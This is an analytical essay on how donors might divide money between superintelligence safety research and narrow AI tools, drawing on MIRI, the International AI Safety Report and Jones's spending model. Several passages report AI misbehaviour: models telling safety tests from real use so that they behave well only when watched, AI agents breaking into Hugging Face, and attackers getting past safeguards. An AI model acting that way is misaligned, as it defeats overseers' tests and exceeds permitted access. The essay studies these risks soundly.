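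In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it now hoped governments would agree to halt development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended such research. Its staff have since drafted the kind of treaty they want, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) still expected catastrophe if anyone built a superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), published that June, lists interviews, public events and six new papers by its governance team.

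### What MIRI's change of mind shows

MIRI's verdict on its own programme deserves a lot of weight, since a charity that depends on donations has good reason not to announce that its main project has failed. Its verdict on everyone else's research is weaker evidence. Lisa Thiergart, then on its staff, dissented in the 2024 update. She thought research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should turn towards technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards.

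One reader thought people might solve the technical problem within ten years. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Shared assumptions have slowed research before. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance thought to carry light, because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Progress came quickly once Einstein dropped that idea.

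This example is a reason to try new approaches, but people remember Einstein because he succeeded, and many hard problems have had no one like him. The small number of alignment researchers may also explain why they achieved little. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* reports that about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its team for aligning more capable AI, and that very little research anywhere had a plan for solving the core difficulties within five years.

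A single failed programme should change a donor's estimate only slightly. Suppose that a donor sees two equally likely possibilities. Either the problem is fairly tractable and each serious research programme has a 20% chance of solving it, or it is very hard and each has a 1% chance. Failures then change the donor's view as follows:

| Programmes that have failed | Chance that the problem is fairly tractable | Chance that the next programme succeeds |
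|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10.5% |
| One | 45% | 9.5% |
| Ten | 11% | 3% |

Ten failures matter much more than one, but only if the programmes were truly different. If all ten relied on one mistaken assumption, they count as little more than a single failure. (The estimate can't fall below 1% here because the example assumes that it can't.)

MIRI's pessimism is also largely about how little time there is for research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by its governance team, proposes a worldwide halt until people understand AI well enough to continue safely, which might take decades of research. The proposal only makes sense if that research could eventually succeed.

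Someone who wants to ignore superintelligence safety can therefore cite MIRI against technical research on a short deadline, but not against every attempt to reduce the danger, because MIRI responded to its failure by trying another way to prevent the same catastrophe. Its supporters still have to show that the new plan is better than the old one. They can't assume that governments will cooperate just because researchers have struggled. Another reader of the 2024 update pointed out that if alignment research seems to go well in the next few years, people may stop listening to an organisation that has publicly called it hopeless.

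### What current methods can do

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, is a regular review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Over 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

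A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes real but limited progress. Developers increasingly combine several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI reads, succeeded less often than before. Skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time within ten attempts.

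If each attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 6.7%.

The safeguards would stop about 93% of single attempts, but an attacker who could try 100 times would have a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. A superintelligence trying to get around its restrictions might be at least as persistent as a human attacker and much more skilled.

The full report, published in February 2026, found that no combination of current methods completely prevents failures such as invented facts and faulty code, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. This is bad news for anyone who hopes to make a superintelligence safe with today's methods, because a single failure could be fatal. The methods may still be useful, since a safeguard can reduce a risk without removing it.

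Even a good safety method protects people only from the AI systems that use it. Bengio notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are less than a year behind the best closed ones. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* adds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. So even if a company spends years making its own AI safe, someone else could have an unsafe one of similar ability within months.

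In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers still list the central safety tasks as unfinished, including checking that a system works as specified and assessing the risk that people lose control of AI.

Safety work can be useful even when a model fails a safety test. Suppose a test reveals, shortly before a planned release, that a developer's new model doesn't reliably stay within the limits set for it, and the developer shelves the release. The problem would remain unsolved, but safety work would have changed what the company did, because someone designed a test that found the fault and the company acted on the result.

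It would be harder to say how much that test reduced the risk, because the developer might have noticed the fault anyway, or customers might have complained about it soon after the release. Anthropic has admitted that its own audits missed serious misalignment, so a company can't count on such tests to work.

Experts disagree widely about how tractable safety work is. MIRI thinks technical success in time is very unlikely, while its critic thought ten years might be enough. Neither view is based on measurement. Kosonen's deliberately cautious estimate for $1 billion of spending is one in 100,000. That is below the 2.5 in 100,000 needed to match the health charity if only people alive today count.

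If the risk is 10%, reducing it by 2.5 in 100,000 removes one four-thousandth of it. A critic who says that safety work has no real chance is claiming that a billion dollars can't achieve even that. Tests and safeguards already prevent some failures in current systems, and companies sometimes act on the test results. This evidence makes the critic's claim hard to defend with confidence, though it isn't conclusive, because a lower rate of prompt injections may have no bearing on human survival. The claim that nobody will solve the whole problem in time is much easier to defend.

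### Whether tests on present systems are enough

In 2012, Karnofsky expected safety work to fail mainly because nobody could test a theory of Friendliness and adjust it. Researchers can now test and adjust fixes for the faults of existing AI models. They still don't know whether a method that works on today's models will work on a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky discussed this in October 2013 with Karnofsky, Amodei and the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) gives the transcript. Yudkowsky said that he trusted statistics as far as they went. If someone draws 1,000 items from a barrel and none is faulty, he would be confident that the next has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of being faulty. A standard formula for estimating such chances, Laplace's rule, agrees:

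(0 faults + 1) ÷ (1,000 draws + 2) ≈ 0.000998.

Test results are a reliable guide to an AI's later behavior only if the later conditions resemble those of the tests. An AI that has behaved well in 10,000 simulations faces a new situation when it first acts in the real world. A superintelligence could also do things no earlier system could, including changing its own code, and each change could permanently alter its goals. Yudkowsky doubted that testing could provide even a 90% guarantee, and thought that anyone who really had one could probably raise it to 99.99999% with a little more effort.

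Steinhardt was less worried about a sudden breakdown. He thought a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked before would fail at ordinary tasks, so developers would have to make systems robust just to make them useful. He pointed to the human brain, which keeps working when it loses a part and has no small core that makes all the decisions. Yudkowsky answered that brains go wrong outside the environment in which they evolved, and that people can't rewrite their own brains.

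They also disagreed about how early developers have to start designing for safety. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of giving MIRI's results to a project about to launch a dangerous AI, because he thought its developers would have to have designed it for safety from the start. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety work people did beforehand, the later they could add safety to a system. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because nobody fully understood some of its parts, such as a vision system.

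The industry built AI the way Yudkowsky feared, from learned systems that nobody fully understands, and then tried to add safety. Today's methods can correct many faults in finished models, which supports Steinhardt. But Yudkowsky's worry that safety methods could fail when circumstances change has also proved reasonable, even for systems far weaker than a superintelligence. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that tests before release don't always predict how a model behaves afterwards. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. A model that can do this may behave well only when it is being tested.

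Present experiments therefore provide part of the feedback that Karnofsky found missing. They show whether a method corrects a known fault in a given model. Researchers can also predict how well the method will work on the next, more capable model and then check. If these predictions kept coming true as models improved, that would be good evidence about how well the method would work on the model after that. It would be much weaker evidence about a system that could escape human control, because no earlier model would have been able to.

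The feedback is more useful if AI improves gradually. If dangerous tendencies appear while models are still weak enough to correct, researchers can learn from their mistakes almost until superintelligence is built. If a model becomes far more capable in a single jump, or its faults stay hidden until it is strong, researchers may run out of chances to adjust.

### How safety work could do harm

The calculations so far leave out the possibility that safety work does harm. Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute believes that much of it makes extinction more likely. He thinks the main danger is the power that a superintelligence would give to anyone who used it, including the power to discover cheap and terrible weapons. A company might build one that always refuses to help with this, but armies or criminals could use similar techniques to build one that would help.

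Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that alignment research speeds up this process by making AI a better product. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, developed the technique from the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but the technique made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience. ChatGPT's success helped start a race between companies to build superintelligence.

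Nielsen thinks researchers have mistaken control over AI for safety from it. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. A swimmer with weak arms should exercise them, but one who thinks of nothing else will become a weightlifter.

Whether he is right about the overall effect depends on the size of two changes. Suppose that without alignment research there is a 20% chance that a superintelligence escapes control and destroys humanity, and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance that people destroy humanity with its help. Humanity then survives with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Now suppose the research cuts the first risk to 15% but raises the second by leaving governments less time to prepare:

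| Risk from human misuse after the research | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 76.5% |
| 13% | 74% |
| 16% | 71.4% |

In this example, the research does harm if it raises the second risk above about 15.3%. Nielsen gives good reasons to expect some increase, but he doesn't estimate its size.

One reply to Nielsen is that companies had strong commercial reasons to make chatbots polite and would have found a way without the safety researchers. If so, the researchers did less harm than Nielsen thinks, but also less good, since the companies would have made the same safety improvements anyway.

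A better reply is that improving government won't save people from a superintelligence that nobody can control, so they need alignment even if they also need much else. Nielsen agrees that control may help, but he objects to making it the main goal when companies already pay for it. He suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society, especially its institutions and defences. Research that helps a company sell its model would usually fail this test, while independent checks on the company's claims could pass it.

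Nielsen admits that he can't see a complete path to success through the alternative, stronger institutions and defences. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's governance team is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because some weapons, particularly biological ones, seem much easier to use than to defend against. Nielsen thinks it would be foolish to assume that laws and governments will improve fast enough to prevent disaster. He is answering an imagined sceptic, who argues that they improved in the past, although people thousands of years ago would also have expected disaster if they had known how much destructive power their descendants would have.

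Safety work can also do harm by making developers too confident. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a developer will release a model only if it thinks the chance of danger is below 5%. Without a test, it releases none. It then buys a test that passes 76 of the 80 safe models and, according to the seller, only 2 of the 20 dangerous ones. A model that passes seems to have a 2.6% chance of being dangerous (2 out of 78), so the developer releases it.

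But if the dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well during it, perhaps 14 of them pass. The developer then releases 90 models, almost one in six of them dangerous, and would have been safer with no test at all.

By contrast, if a reckless company would have released all 100 models anyway, even the bad test stops 6 of the 20 dangerous ones. False confidence is therefore most harmful among cautious developers, and donors can reduce it by paying independent researchers to find out how easily a model can fool the tests.

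## How timing and other people's effort change the best division

Two donors who agree on the odds that safety research succeeds can still divide the same budget very differently. One may expect superintelligence in five years and the other in fifty, or they may disagree about whether other people already fund safety well enough.

### How long a tool stays useful

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely. 80,000 Hours has put it at around 2030. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, expects AI to change a huge amount within ten years but sees a reasonable chance it won't surpass people by then. Investment in AI can't keep growing at its recent rate. He thinks that if AI hasn't surpassed people by the time that growth ends, the chance of it doing so in any later year will be much lower, and the wait could be long. The Center for Reducing Suffering's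 *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* adds that many experts doubt today's language models will lead to AGI, and that electricity and the internet took time to change the world.

A more capable AI may eventually do a narrow AI tool's job better, so the tool's total benefit depends on when that AI arrives. Suppose a tool for reading scans starts helping patients in year 2. Patients get three years of benefit if a better AI replaces it in year 5, or 23 years if the replacement comes in year 25. The table adds two slower projects and assumes that each tool does the same amount of good every year.

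| When the tool starts helping | Years of benefit if AI replaces it in year 5 | Years of benefit if AI replaces it in year 25 | Average if both dates are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 3 | 23 | 13 |
| Year 3 | 2 | 22 | 12 |
| Year 6 | 0 | 19 | 9.5 |

Delaying the first tool by a year removes a third of its benefit if AI arrives early, but only about 4% if AI arrives late. Donors who expect short timelines should therefore prefer tools that are nearly ready. But they shouldn't reject a tool just because AI might replace it soon. For the tool that starts in year 2, an even chance of early replacement cuts the expected benefit by a little under half, from 23 years to 13.

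Some projects hardly depend on AI timelines. An insecticide-treated bednet lasts about three years, so a charity buying nets today has to reconsider only if AI will transform malaria control within that time.

### Whether advanced AI makes other work pointless

By 2025, some people who worked on global health or farm animals, and some of their potential funders, were asking whether AI had made that work pointless. In a reply published that year, a team of researchers who compare causes accepted that AI projects might be the best use of money, but not that everything else was useless or nearly so.

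The argument the researchers heard most often was that a safe superintelligence will solve the other problems anyway. They replied that near-term projects do good in the meantime, and asked how intelligence alone would remove the obstacles. People have to invent a solution, make it practical and then deliver it, and politics can block delivery. Excellent treatments for HIV already exist, yet the researchers cite an estimate that political failures will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

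The researchers expected AI to help most with problems that nobody is using it to make worse. No industry wants malaria to become harder to cure, but meat companies can use AI to make factory farming more profitable while others use it to develop substitutes. Even a superintelligence that did what people want might expand factory farming, since most people buy factory-farmed products. One reader thought AI could make meat substitutes dominant within a couple of years, because investors could build many factories at once. The researchers conceded that building factories was not a serious obstacle, but argued that laws and people's reluctance to change what they eat would still slow the shift.

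Their weakest reply was that the argument would make safety research pointless too, because a superintelligence could also take that over. A superintelligence can be trusted with safety research only after somebody has made it safe, although weaker AIs might help before then.

The researchers used much the same reasoning as in the vaccine example to answer the claim that nothing else matters if an unsafe superintelligence kills everyone. They added that nobody stops all other work because of the risk of nuclear war. Some catastrophes would also leave people alive but under a permanent dictatorship, and work outside AI might help to prevent that.

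A more cautious argument is that AI will change the world so unpredictably that charities should save their money until the change has happened. The researchers answered that some knowledge will last, such as what causes chickens to suffer, and that a field loses its experts if it stops work. Pandemic monitoring and international cooperation might also help governments handle an AI crisis. People have overestimated how completely a technology would change the world before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed, or a single government would rule the world.

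These are good reasons to think that other work still has value. But a critic pointed out that a project can keep all its value and still do less good than a safety grant. The researchers said they had not tried to compare the two, though they doubted that AI projects always do more good.

Another reader suggested that AI might remove 50% to 90% of the value of other projects. Suppose a narrow AI tool would do three times as much good as a safety grant without this loss. If the tool keeps 30% of its value, it does 0.9 times as much good as the grant, and if it keeps 40%, it does 1.2 times as much. Nobody can estimate the discount precisely enough to settle a comparison that close. The researchers declined to apply one discount to everything, because AI makes some projects more valuable. For example, if AI teaches many people how to make biological weapons, controlling the ingredients becomes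 more important.

### Acting early or waiting

A donor who favours safety research could keep the money and give it later. In a 2010 discussion, one commenter gave reasons for and against waiting. One reason to wait was that the people who would one day run AI research at a government agency, Google or a hedge fund could take precautions themselves, and would know much more than anyone did in 2010. Early donors may therefore be paying for work that others would do better.

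However, early work insures against surprises. Just as research into artificially cooling the planet would be very valuable if the climate warmed unexpectedly fast, a cheap safety plan would be very valuable if AI turned out to be surprisingly easy to build. If AI takes a long time to develop, early work can build on itself as students extend a line of research and officials learn about the problem. Studying the problem also helps people decide whether to spend more on it.

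Both sides turned out to be partly right. Others did join in, and spending rose enormously, but early grants have also paid for teams that were ready when a company needed them. OpenAI turned to two groups for outside help in investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Such a team would have been hard to assemble after the break-in.

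### What people spend now

The whole field of AI safety spent about $9 million in 2017, according to an estimate in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, lists funders whose grants add up to roughly $540 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
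| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| All others listed | About $80 million | About $180 million |

Many of these figures are guesses, and the bulletin counts some grants twice. The figures also leave out safety work that companies and governments fund directly. Nvidia, for instance, has pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British safety researchers, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026).

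Spending on AI itself is much larger. Investors put $23 billion into new AI laboratories in two years, or $11.5 billion a year, which is more than six times the expected safety grants for 2026. Established companies spend more on top of that. Charities also fund useful AI. The Gates Foundation has pledged $1 billion over two years for projects such as training models on local languages, improving health and advising small farmers (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*).

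Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) cites an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in broad potential spending, and asks how much would reach AI safety and how much the field could use well. Even 5% of Berger's $40 billion would be $2 billion a year, more than all the grants expected in 2026.

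This is a reason for safety donors to give soon. If each doubling of yearly spending does the same amount of good, the effect of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total. The rise from $540 million to $1.8 billion would already have cut that effect by 70%, unless good opportunities also increased. Some new ones probably did appear, since agents can now test safety methods cheaply. New money may also be unreliable because, as Stan points out, the budgets for independent checks on AI companies would come to depend on those companies' share prices.

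### Dividing 100 units

A group that wants to do the most good should give each additional dollar to whichever kind of project would do more good with it. As the best opportunities are funded, the two marginal effects move closer together, and the division is best when they are equal. If one kind of project still has the larger marginal effect after receiving the whole budget, the group should fund only that kind.

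Suppose the group has 100 units of money. It gives x to superintelligence safety and y to narrow AI projects, and

good done = a × ln(1 + x/10) + ln(1 + y/10).

The natural logarithm, ln, rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The number a is how many times more good safety does when both receive the same amount. The next unit does a ÷ (10 + x) of good in safety and 1 ÷ (10 + y) in narrow AI. Setting these equal, with x + y = 100, gives

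x = (110a − 10) ÷ (a + 1).

| Value of a | Units for safety | Units for narrow AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 |
| 9 | 98 | 2 |
| 11 or more | 100 | 0 |

When a is 9, the next unit of effort does about 0.083 units of good in either area. When a is 11, the hundredth unit of safety work does as much good as the first bit of narrow AI work (0.1 per unit). Above 11, all the effort therefore goes to safety, even though safety's importance is still finite.

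Whether to put all the money into safety depends on the best narrow AI opportunities as well as on *a*. If the formula for narrow projects were ln(1 + y), the first dollars spent on them would do ten times as much good, and *a* would have to reach 110 before all the money should go to safety. So a few excellent narrow projects can be worth a little funding even when safety is far more important overall.

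But when a is 9, giving all 100 units to safety does more than 99.9% as much good as the ideal division, while an even split does 83% as much. People who think safety is about nine times as valuable as narrow AI should therefore worry much more about giving safety too little than about giving narrow AI nothing.

Timing enters through a. Suppose a is 1.5 when a narrow AI tool helps people for 23 years. Safety should then get 62 units. If the tool helps for only three years, it does 3/23 as much good, and a rises to

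1.5 × 23 ÷ 3 = 11.5,

so safety should get everything. This assumes that safety research is just as useful at short notice. If it loses the same share of its value because researchers run out of time, a stays at 1.5 and the division doesn't change. So short timelines favour safety only if they do less damage to safety research than to the tools.

### Why small donors can specialise

A donor with $1,000 can't noticeably change the effect of each additional dollar in a field that receives $1.8 billion a year. Unless the two options are equally good, that donor should give the whole $1,000 to the better one.

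Whether a donor should choose safety or narrow AI depends on what others have already given. If a is still 9 and others have given 90 units to safety and 10 to narrow AI, the next unit does 0.09 of good in safety and 0.05 in narrow AI, so the donor should choose safety. If others have given 99 and 1, the next unit does about 0.083 of good in safety and 0.091 in narrow AI, so the donor should choose narrow AI. The ideal division for the field is much the same in both cases, but the donor gives only to whichever area has less than its ideal share.

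A funder as large as Coefficient Giving can't reason this way, because its own grants use up the best opportunities. It expects to provide more than half of the listed safety money in 2026, so it has to consider how good its last grant will be as well as its first. Smaller funders can have strong preferences without doing harm. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about 86% of its money to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The Gates Foundation concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI and does less to fund safeguards, so the two funders' budgets can offset each other.

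This works only if donors pay attention to one another. If thousands notice the same gap and fill it in the same month, they will give it too much. They also need to know how new the other money is. The *AI safety funder bulletin* observes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big safety funders have long been in the field, so AI's growing prominence has not yet brought in many new ones.

### Skills and moral uncertainty

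People are less interchangeable than dollars. Suppose that in a year an imaging engineer could produce ten units of work on scanners or two on safety, while a mathematician could produce four of either. If a unit of safety is worth three units of scanner work, then

- the engineer does 10 units of good with scanners and 6 with safety;
- the mathematician does 4 with scanners and 12 with safety.

Each should specialise, but in different fields. If a unit of safety work were worth more than five units of scanner work, the engineer should switch to safety too.

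Salaries are also a clue to how much a field needs another altruist. MacAskill says that some employers now pay new technical safety researchers about $1 million a year, including shares, so many talented people will do this work whether or not they care about saving the world. He thinks people who do care could usually achieve more in neglected areas, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, or working out whether AI systems have interests of their own. This argument from neglectedness is a reason to move effort out of technical safety research, but not into narrow AI tools.

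He admits that these areas have few organisations and fellowships, so most people who want to enter them will have to do something else first. He suggests that about 15% of people in the effective altruism movement should work outside its traditional causes for now, rising to 30% or more. He also plans to reassess his own focus after about five years, which is a sensible way to specialise when nobody knows how fast AI will develop.

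Uncertainty about facts doesn't by itself justify dividing a budget. Suppose the effectiveness of safety research, a, is equally likely to be 1 or 17. Because the good done is proportional to a, the group should act on the average, which is 9. The best division is then 98 to 2, the same as if the group knew that a was 9.

Moral uncertainty is harder to handle, because if a donor averages across moral views, the view with the larger numbers determines the division almost regardless of how plausible it is. Suppose a is 2 if only people alive today count and 200 if future people count as well, and the donor thinks the two views are equally likely to be right. The average is 101, so everything goes to safety. If the donor gave the second view only a 5% chance, the average would be 11.9 and everything would still go to safety.

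The donor could avoid this by working out the best division under each view and averaging the results. If only people alive today count, 70% of the money should go to safety, and if future people count too, all of it should. If each view has a 50% chance of being right, the donor gives 85% to safety and 15% to narrow AI. This division does less good according to the averaged a, but that average assumes both views measure good on the same scale, which is doubtful.

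The Center for Reducing Suffering also recommends a middle course of taking AI seriously without letting it dominate everything. For example, it favours building a field of suffering-focused AI governance, which would be useful under many timelines. This is reasonable advice for a movement, but it doesn't mean every member should do a little of everything.

### What a government could justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what a whole country should spend. For the most part, he counts only people already alive. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual American GDP per head. Americans also gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate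 of about 0.3%.

In Jones's model, people spend a share s of their income on safety in each of T years and consume the rest. At the end they face a single risk of extinction:

risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)].

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable part that spending one full year of GDP would eliminate. In his main case, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. At the best s, the value of the consumption lost to a little more spending equals the value of the expected years of life gained.

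Jones estimates that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the danger is five years away, the figure rises to 16.9%, and if it is 20 years away, it falls to 10.2% because people have longer to spend. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the ten-year figure to 29.5%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

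Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even 1% of American GDP would be over $310 billion a year, about 170 times the safety grants expected in 2026.

However, the 15.8% figure does not agree with Jones's own inputs. Spending that share for ten years costs each person 1.58 years' income, or about $88,000 at the $56,000 a year he uses. In return, the risk falls by 0.33 percentage points. He values a life ten years from now at $7.5 million, or about $6.8 million after discounting, so the reduction is worth

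0.0033 × $6.8 million ≈ $22,000,

a quarter of what it costs. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income, but measures the value of a life in multiples of one year's income, which makes lives count ten times too much against consumption.

With matching units, the best share is zero at the 1% risk he uses in his main case, 8.3% at a 5% risk, and 15.8% at a 10% risk. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His conclusion that a country should spend a great deal therefore holds for the risks that many researchers expect, but not for his main case.

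The model also assumes that money does very little to reduce risk. Spending a full year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. The first billion dollars would lower it by about one in 10 million, roughly 90 times less than Kosonen's deliberately cautious estimate of one in 100,000. If Kosonen is right, that billion would save 3,400 of about 340 million Americans in expectation, a benefit of $34 billion by the government's standard. A government could then justify spending much more than anyone does today, even if 15.8% of GDP is far too high.

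This doesn't tell a donor how to divide a budget. A government willing to pay up to $10 million to prevent a death should welcome a way to do it for much less, but a donor who can already save a life for $5,000 should apply a standard 2,000 times stricter. Kosonen's figure of $12,500 per life easily meets the government's standard but not the donor's, unless the donor also counts future people.

### Whether attention to one takes resources from the other

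So far we have assumed that the total amount of money is fixed. Some critics go further and argue that talk of extinction has already taken attention and money from present problems. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* made a similar complaint in 2023, urging people to stop talking about a future AI "doomsday" while AI was already causing harm.

AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the social effects of automated systems, made the charge in more detail two years later. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) claim that calculations about speculative disasters redirect "attention and resources" away from the harm AI does today. They cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given to safety research, OpenAI's grants for work on superhuman AI, and a British alignment programme backed by governments and industry. They accept that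 work on present and future harms could in theory inform each other, but think this fails in practice because multiplying even a small risk by countless future lives makes every present concern look minor.

That fairly describes what happens when a donor averages moral views with very different numbers. But their examples show only that safety research received money. To show that it took the money from work on present harms, they would need to know what the donors would otherwise have funded. Instead of making an alignment grant, Open Philanthropy might have funded pandemic research or kept the money invested.

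Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the claim about public attention. In three online experiments in 2024, they divided 10,800 people in the United States and Britain into groups. One read five news items about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

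Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment people also rated AI as more capable of causing those. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

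In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, those who had read about extinction gave ratings 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The published figures for that experiment imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

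The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the claim about distraction is untrue. The experiments don't support so strong a conclusion, because they measured concern, not budgets. A participant can rate both dangers ten out of ten, but a foundation has to divide its money between them, and a parliamentary committee has to divide its hearing time. The experiments also measured reactions to a handful of headlines, while the critics object to years of lobbying and grants. Because the questions were about the harm AI does, the results also provide little evidence about support for tools that read scans or forecast rain.

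Concern about AI's present-day problems may help superintelligence safety. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that worry about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. A campaigner who wants strict rules for superintelligence might win more support by starting with those problems, though rules that address them won't necessarily make a superintelligence safer.

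Safety grants are growing quickly in 2026, and the Gates Foundation pledged its $1 billion for useful AI in the same year. These totals for charitable giving don't suggest that one side is taking money from the other. But both can grow while new money is arriving, and each might still have grown faster without the other.

Crowding out is much easier to find where a budget or a group of people is fixed. When 80,000 Hours decided to put its proactive effort into AGI, its staff had less time for new work on other problems. MacAskill reports that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses, and students who join the safety groups might otherwise have heard about malaria as well. To find out whether the same happens with money, researchers could compare foundations that began to fund safety with similar ones that didn't, and check whether the first group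 cut its other grants.
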